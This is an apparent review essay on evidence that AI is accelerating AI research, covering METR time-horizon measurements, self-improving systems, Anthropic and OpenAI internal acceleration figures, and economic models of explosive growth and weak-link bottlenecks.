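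METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot with a newer design, which avoids the problem of asking people to give up AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is the most direct evidence here that a better model speeds up work on AI. But the pilot covers a single task whose result can be measured by timing the program, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

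### The time horizon

METR's most widely used measure, the time horizon, compares AI with people working alone. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%.

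The figure describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| Model | METR's result published | Time horizon |
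|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The last row of the table comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update for which METR added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than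 40 hours.

Hyperbolic growth would make the doubling time shrink. METR tested a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better, but the trend has since become steeper. More money and computing power could also explain this change, so the steeper trend alone isn't evidence of a self-improvement loop.

The individual time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR had nearly run out of tasks that were hard enough for the model. METR (2026) acknowledged that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks in its suite at the time, and it had to estimate the others. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The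 doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

Equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as difficult for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have exaggerated progress while models were crossing the range from two to 30 minutes, but it cannot explain the rapid growth since o3, which was already past that range.

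The larger problem is how well the tasks represent real work. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, and the people who set the human times lacked the background an employee would have. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures for real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

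Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so people could still be needed for it even if a model can complete week-long programming tasks.

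### Systems that improve AI or themselves

Other researchers have built systems that carry out part of the self-improvement loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), separates the thing being improved from the "improver", the procedure that proposes changes, tests them and decides which to keep. A system can keep producing better programs with an improver that never changes, but recursive self-improvement requires the improver to get better too.

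AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to write many variants of a program. It scores the variants automatically and builds the next batch from the best ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang and colleagues (2025), is a programming agent that rewrites its own scaffold and keeps the versions that do well on coding tests. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, let an agent edit the code that trains a small language model, run it for five minutes, and keep any change that improved the result. R-Zero, by Huang and colleagues (2025), trains two copies of a model against each other, one inventing mathematics problems and the other solving them.

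| System | What changed | What stayed fixed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Programs that run Google's data centres and AI training | The Gemini models writing them | Gemini's training time fell 1% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own scaffold | The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Score on a coding test rose from 20% to 50% |
| Karpathy's experiments | Training code of a small model | The agent editing the code | Training time fell 11% |
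| R-Zero | The model itself and its practice problems | The training method | Average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 |

AlphaEvolve came closest to improving itself at an industrial scale, since it sped up the training of the family of models it runs on. It made one important piece of the training software 23% faster, which reduced the total training time by 1%. But a 1% saving does little to speed up work on the next model, and nobody showed that the next version found a larger saving. Google DeepMind's researchers called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

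Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A second round a few days later gained less, cutting the time by a further 8% to 1.65 hours. There was no particular reason to expect a larger gain, because the model the agent was improving was far too weak to do research and played no part in the second round. The changes carried over to a model with twice as many layers, but that model was still tiny. Gundlach and colleagues compared old and new networks and found that the value of a change can depend heavily on scale.

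R-Zero does change the model from round to round, but the average score rose by 5.5 points in the first round and by only about one more point over the next two. The system trained on answers it had worked out itself, and as the problems it invented got harder, the share it got right fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Any system that supplies its own feedback risks learning from its mistakes in this way, and Liu and colleagues note that models that correct themselves without outside evidence sometimes get worse.

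The Darwin Gödel Machine offers the best evidence that an improved system can be better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. After 80 rounds, that version scored about 39%, compared with 50% when the improved agents did the rewriting. But the full system's best score rose in irregular steps and did not speed up. Its useful changes included better tools for editing files and making several attempts before choosing one. A fixed model can benefit from only a limited number of such changes.

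In a 2026 follow-up, *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the system rewrite the improver as well. The system gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its results, and these changes also helped it improve at new kinds of tasks. This is a real but small improvement to the improver, and it isn't evidence of an intelligence explosion.

Shrinking gains on a test do not rule out an intelligence explosion, because a score can't go above 100% and the last few points are often the hardest to gain. More importantly, only companies that train frontier models can find out whether each new model speeds up work on its successor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on evidence from inside one of these companies.

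### More code and few extra releases

Two field studies from 2026 followed programmers in their ordinary work. One of them, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* by He and colleagues, studied 802 developers at a firm that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was apparently not much worse. But an output target also gives staff a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, which would raise the count even if they did no more work.

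Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match the extra activity.

A bottleneck could produce this gap. Before users get a new version of a program, someone has to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. For example, coding might take 36% of the time behind a release (a figure invented to fit the two results). If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the whole process takes 77% of the original time, which allows 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 56%.

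There are other possible explanations besides bottlenecks. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote 47% more lines for each hour of expected work when they could use AI, so some of the extra activity may be longer code that does the same job. Programmers may also be taking on projects that few people want and that weren't worth the trouble before, which would fit both the downloads and the gap between speed and value in METR's survey. Or the increase in releases may come later than the increase in code.

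AI research follows a similar process, but with experiments on scarce chips in place of some of the reviewing and testing. Progress therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the slower steps. In the example, the rest of the work would have to go about 1.7 times as fast for the number of releases to double.

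## What AI laboratories report about AI speeding up their own research

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help. This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up AI progress, but it doesn't show that AI could keep doing so without a growing supply of chips, staff and money. Outsiders also cannot check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published version.

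### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR kept a small team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff, inside Anthropic from August to October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR could not use those models freely.

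The main measurement relies on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
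| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

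The choice of baseline also affects the measured acceleration. METR's baseline starts six months before the first reasoning models appeared. When they appeared, the yearly rise in Epoch AI's public index went from 6 points to 14. If Anthropic's index had risen at those two rates, it would have averaged about 11.5 points a year over the baseline, and a steady 14 points a year would look like a 1.2-fold acceleration. This can explain only a small part of a doubling. The public index also shows some recent acceleration, since Claude Fable 5.2's record score was about nine points above the trend of 14 points a year.

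METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". The speed-up therefore comes mainly from people working with AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

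Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which economists would need to calculate the return to research, r. METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

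### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress. In April 2026 the company described the speed-up as "well short of" that threshold, and in its public risk report in August it wrote that AI had accelerated progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

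METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little evidence that a doubling has already happened. METR's own figures do not settle whether it has. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending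 on how one counts the other 20%.

### From more code to faster research

Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. In about 90% of the work, Claude does at least large parts under close human direction. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

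The share of the work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If the pieces of work were done one after another, each took equally long, and Claude did its 26% instantly, the whole would go only 35% faster. Claude's help with the remaining work adds to this, but the pieces it leads may also be the less important ones.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what this could mean for research in a note whose assumptions some colleagues dispute (Kwa 2026). He assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result barely changes whether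 or not other work can easily replace coding.

Research also needs computing power, and Kwa borrows a rule in which the pace of research depends on labour raised to the power 0.55 and computing power raised to the power 0.45. Under this rule, a 2.8-fold gain in labour alone makes research about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to AI's part of METR's later estimate, though the agreement may be a coincidence. AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. If the true increase in useful code is only 4.4-fold, as Kwa's rough correction suggests, the rule makes research about 1.5 times as fast.

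Estimates differ widely on how much more productive staff must become before progress doubles. Kwa's rule gives 3.5-fold, while Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about fivefold. The same post quotes an earlier Anthropic estimate that a doubling would need roughly ten times the gain the company had observed. Staff were reporting a fourfold gain, so this implies about fortyfold. If that estimate had been right, AI could hardly have caused most of a doubling by October.

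### OpenAI's figures

In September, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

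People still set the priorities and judged the results, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The number of experiments per researcher was at a record high, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal. One channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help had become quieter, apparently because agents now answer many of the questions.

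OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measures work done without such help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

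The success rate on single tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast, but a project usually needs several tasks to succeed. If agents have a 46% chance of completing each of three tasks, independently of the others, they finish all three unaided about one time in ten. At March's rate, they would have done so about one time in eighty. Agents could therefore become much more reliable at such projects soon after their success rate on single tasks passes 80% or 90%.

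Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) calls these tasks "delegated". Researchers may avoid delegating work they expect agents to fail at, which would raise the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder work of the same length, which would lower it. A rise in the rate could therefore reflect better agents or a change in the tasks they are given.

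### Why a doubled pace is not yet self-sustaining

Acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue with staff, computing power and other outside inputs held fixed, but all of these are changing at Anthropic and OpenAI. Kwa calculates that if a company's computing power triples every year, that growth alone raises its effective research input about 1.6-fold a year. If computing power grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, but AI's help would account for only a factor of two.

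Labs need money for chips and staff. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Their combined growth rate can rise even if neither company's does, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total.

METR's finding about training compute rules out only one of these explanations, because companies also use chips to run experiments and agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents rose from just over $600 a day at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 a day in the November report. Some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI therefore depends on buying more computing power for AI workers, and only the growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from the loop itself.

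A single large gain would not keep the loop going either. If a new model doubled every researcher's output and later models added nothing, the pace would double once, then fall gradually as ideas got harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues apply their 15% threshold to each index point, and they assume that total research effort has been tripling every year. On that assumption, if staff and chips stopped growing, AI would have to triple research effort every year just to hold the pace steady. Kwa estimates that AI's total effect on Anthropic's research by mid-2026 was a factor of 1.8.

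### How far to trust the figures

AI companies have reasons both to exaggerate and to hide acceleration. Reports of a faster pace attract investors and staff, and executives who declare that the singularity has begun benefit if people believe them. But such reports can also attract regulators and show competitors which methods work. Some companies use the figures to argue for restraint. OpenAI published its September report at the same time as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). It is therefore hard to guess which way a company's figures are biased. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes public evidence on the subject as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

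METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also pointed out that the report relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders could not see.

Still, METR depends on Anthropic for access, and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR's estimate and Anthropic's private one draw on much of the same internal data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.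 For the September figures, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether its agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

### Figures that would show the loop strengthening or stalling

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company allocates computing power. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* adds the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff, and how researchers divide their time. These figures would show how much companies rely on AI, but reliance can grow without strengthening the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The following figures would test that loop more directly.

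| Figure | If the loop is strengthening | If it is stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress, adjusted for growth in chips, staff and spending | Keeps rising | Levels off or falls |
| Gain in research speed from each new model, on the same tasks | Grows with each index point | Shrinks with each index point |
| Unaided success at the weakest kinds of task | Catches up with the strongest | Stays low while the rest improve |
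| Generation time, from one main training run to the next | Keeps shrinking | Stops shrinking |

Companies would have to publish these figures every quarter, using the same tasks and definitions each time. Kwa cites code output per person at Anthropic over three quarters, when it was 2.5, then 5.8, then 8 times its old level. By the square-root rule, researchers' output rose 52% between the first and second quarters and only 17% between the second and third. Two increases are far too few to establish a slowdown, especially since the first coincided with a much stronger model, Mythos Preview. The test scores could also mislead, because Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on more and more benchmarks, and an index built from those benchmarks could level off even while research was still speeding up.

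## Economic models of growth when machines can do all work

Even if AI research began to accelerate on its own, the rest of the economy might not, because it would still need people to build houses, nurse patients and repair machines, and they would work at about the same pace as before. In economists' growth models, growth stays steady because labour is scarce. Machines that could do every job, including making more machines, would remove that limit. The models then predict growth several times faster than today's and, under some conditions, a mathematical singularity. Economists disagree about how long the last few tasks that need people would hold growth back.

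### Why scarce labour keeps growth steady

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, contrasts this steady pace with the progress of the desktop computer, which has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s. (Charles Jones is the economist whose research equation underlies many models of self-improving AI.)

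The usual explanation starts from diminishing returns to capital. A workforce with twice as many machines doesn't make twice as much, because each worker can run only so many of them. In a common textbook version, doubling the machines raises output by only 26%. Meanwhile, the capital stock grows through investment and shrinks through wear:

growth of capital = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

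Suppose people save and invest 30% of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a year's output initially equals one third of the capital stock. Capital at first grows by 0.30 × 1/3 − 0.05, or 5% a year. But with a fixed workforce, output grows more slowly than capital, so output per unit of capital falls. By the time capital has doubled, it is growing by only 1.3% a year. Capital stops growing at 2.8 times its starting level, with output 1.4 times as high, because all investment goes into replacing worn-out machines. After that, only more workers or better technology can raise output.

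If machines can do every job, output no longer depends on the number of workers. Twice as many machines make twice as much, so output per unit of capital stays the same however much capital accumulates. The formula for the growth of capital then also gives the growth rate of the whole economy, and that rate doesn't fall as capital accumulates. If the saving and depreciation rates stay the same, it depends only on how productive the machines are.

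| Output per unit of capital | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One sixth | 0% | Never |
| One third | 5% | 14 years |
| One | 25% | 3 years |

A value of one means that a machine produces goods worth its own price every year. One third is close to the present figure for the whole economy, but people contribute much of today's output, so nobody can infer from it what an economy run entirely by machines would produce. Expensive, clumsy robots might not produce enough to replace themselves, and firms would then keep hiring people. Growth also depends on the saving rate, and if people invested 20% of output instead of 30%, it would be 1.7% in the middle row and 15% in the last.

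This growth is fast but exponential, so it does not lead to a mathematical singularity. It requires only machines that can do ordinary work, not superintelligence. Trammell and Korinek review the literature on AI that can do essentially all work and find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models. Automating research too would speed up the change, but automating research alone might not cause it.

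### When automation leads to a mathematical singularity

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out when growth would go beyond this. In their simplest case, machines make all the goods and technology improves at a steady rate. The growth rate then rises without limit, although output stays finite on every date. Suppose output per unit of capital starts at one third and rises by 3% a year. With the same saving and depreciation rates, output grows by 8% in the first year (5% from more machines and 3% from better ones) and by 16% a year twenty years later.

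A mathematical singularity can occur if machines do all the research instead. More capital then produces more ideas, which raise output, which pays for more capital. In their example, doubling the capital doubles the pace of research, and output becomes infinite at a finite date if the return to research, r, is above 1, the same threshold as in the models of AI software. Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32 for the whole US economy, so on that evidence, automating research alone would not produce a singularity.

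That estimate is based on human researchers, though. Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists, has argued that ideas get harder to find partly because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. A machine that could absorb far more of existing knowledge might avoid this problem. But if ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are gone, machines would face the same difficulty.

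A mathematical singularity can occur without full automation. Suppose machines do half the work in both production and research, and a 1% larger stock of ideas leads to 0.5% more new ideas a year. Output then becomes infinite at a finite date if a 1% larger stock of ideas also raises the output of goods by more than 0.5%. Charles Jones later marked a step in the published proof as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one.

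This result depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which equals 1 in the half-automated example. If it is below 1, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit growth, however cheap the rest become. In an example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so the automated share approaches 100% without ever reaching it. Yet growth settles at a steady rate, and labour still earns about two thirds of income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend relatively little on them. Steady growth in the past is therefore compatible with a great deal of automation.

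They also consider a superintelligence that improves itself without limit but does only intellectual work. If production also needs physical work, such a machine raises output only modestly unless it finds ways to make physical work more productive. Even then, people might have less reason to invest in research. If each invention needs a machine step and a human step, and machines make every product obsolete almost at once, nobody earns enough from the human step to pay for it.

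### Using AI's earnings to buy chips and data

The measured returns to AI research mostly concern a feedback loop within software, but higher economic output can strengthen that loop from outside. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of feedback. Progress in one research field helps others, as when better software helps engineers design better chips, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop, in which a richer economy buys more computing power and collects more data, which may relieve the shortages that would otherwise slow AI research.

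When AI's own earnings pay for more chips, the chips become part of the loop, which can push a software loop that is close to the threshold past it. In an invented example, a software loop has a growth exponent of 0.9, so it fizzles out on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose that each 1% gain in efficiency also earns enough to buy 0.25% more chips, and that 1% more chips leads to 0.6% more discoveries. The purchases then add 0.15 to the exponent, raising it to 1.05, which is above the threshold.

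In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors. Their model reaches a mathematical singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not change this conclusion if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough, but how fast that would happen is disputed. Six years is also short compared with the time it takes to build power stations and chip factories, so the real economy would probably fall behind the model well before the singularity.

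### Weak links

The main objection to explosive growth applies Thorstad's point about bottlenecks in AI research to the whole economy. Economists call the slow but essential steps weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold.

Suppose every product needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and people now spend 90% of their working time on tasks that machines will take over. If machines do those tasks x times as productively and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, output is the weighted harmonic mean of the productivities, 1/(0.9/x + 0.1).

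| Productivity at 90% of tasks | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Infinite | 10 |

Output rises no more than tenfold, however much the machines improve. Almost all of the gain comes from the first hundredfold improvement, and unlimited improvement after that adds less than a tenth to output. Any further growth has to come from the people who do the remaining tasks.

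Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a more flexible formula in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If tasks that account for a share s of the economy's costs become infinitely productive, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − s))<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They prefer a σ of 0.3.

- *Software* makes up about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 1%, or by 2% if σ were 0.5.
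- *Half of all paid work*, which they use to represent intellectual work, accounts for about a third of output. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 19%.
- *Nine tenths of the economy* would raise output 2.7-fold, or tenfold if σ were 0.5.

These gains are so small partly because "nothing else changes" means that the displaced workers do not take up other tasks. If machines made 90% of human work free and all the displaced workers moved to the remaining 10%, those tasks would have ten times as many workers, and the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be 27-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Retraining that many people would take years, so the smaller figure describes the short run better. Both gains are finite, which is the main point of the objection, but a 27-fold gain would still be a major economic change.

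The history of computing supports the idea of weak links. According to Jones's May 2026 slides, information technology's share of US value added stayed between about 3% and 4.5% from 1985 to 2025, even though computers became widespread, because their prices fell so fast. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks. They had no direct record of which tasks machines took over, so they used estimates from ChatGPT's research tool. Halving those figures reduces their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

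One set of forecasts combines weak links with a loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate seen in private business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and eventually do every task, income becomes infinite around 2060. At the slower rate, it makes no visible difference for the next 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3% of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes if machines do every task. If people keep 3%, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work.

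Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. Weak links delay benefits more than harms, because one broken link can cause a disaster. In 2025 he calculated that people should be willing to give up more than a year's income to avoid a 1% risk of dying from AI. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of output each year on reducing the risk.

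### Whether AGI leaves any tasks to people

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. Optimists reply that a machine able to do everything leaves no task that only people can do. Bayesian Investor makes this case against Jones in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) and questions his fixed list of tasks. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, expecting AI to be more general and automation to come sooner than Jones assumes.

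The reply is logically correct, and it holds in Jones and Tonetti's own model, where growth explodes once people have no essential tasks left. But AGI, as most people define it, does intellectual work. Wiring an old house or lifting a patient also takes a capable robot, and someone has to build hundreds of millions of them. The weak-link objection therefore becomes a question of how long it would take to go from AI that can do any desk job to machines that can also do every physical job at lower cost than people.

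Some jobs may stay human because customers want a person to do them. People still pay to watch chess grandmasters, although computers play far better, and many would not accept a verdict from a machine judge. Such jobs might slow measured growth, because people who already had plenty of cheap goods would spend a larger share of their income on services that machines could not provide. Robots could still build more factories and robots.

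### What the economic figures show so far

The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such growth in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, a 2015 working paper that he revised and published in 2021. He reasoned that if information technology were about to replace labour, several economic measures should already be changing, and he checked each one in US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result |
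|---|---|
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Prices of capital goods fall ever faster | No |
| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Yes |
| Wages grow ever faster | No |
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No |

Even the two signs that were present were changing so slowly that he estimated a singularity was roughly a century away. His estimate extrapolates trends from before modern AI, so it is much weaker evidence about AI than about the computers of the time.

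More recent figures allow a rough update on two of the signs. Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of income at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023, which fits Nordhaus's second sign, but growth did not speed up over that period. Capital's share may also have risen for reasons other than automation, such as companies gaining market power or more people working for themselves.

US productivity growth has slowed. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, reports that output per hour rose by an average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% a year since then.

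Productivity growth is a more reliable sign than growth in total output that AI is replacing labour as the source of growth. Building a data centre, for example, adds to output during construction, even if the finished centre never makes anyone more productive. To be convincing evidence, productivity growth would have to rise well above its old range and stay there for several years.

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that growth will accelerate. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argued that inventions such as electric light, running water and the car transformed life between 1870 and 1970 in ways that could happen only once, and that computers have done less. *The End of History?* (Sharma, Kumar and Jakhar, 2024) attributes the disagreement between Gordon and Kurzweil to the evidence each uses. Gordon examines the output that workers have produced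 over fairly short periods, while Kurzweil looks at what the newest technology can do over much longer ones. The paper also cites the economist Jakub Growiec, who replies that change is accelerating even though the growth figures do not show it.

Gordon's argument is strong evidence against assuming that impressive technology must soon raise growth, since computing improved enormously while productivity growth slowed. It applies less to machines that could do all work, because every computer so far has needed people to do the tasks it could not. Jones adds that growth might have slowed without the great inventions of the past, in which case AI might only keep growth at 2%. Steady growth today does not rule out a sudden change, since in Hanson's sequence of growth modes a new mode can begin with no warning in the overall growth rate.

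### Land, energy and raw materials

An economy that no longer needed labour would still need land and raw materials for its machines. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, argues that AI will not create more land or natural resources. AI could provide unlimited entertainment on screens, but energy and physical goods would remain scarce.

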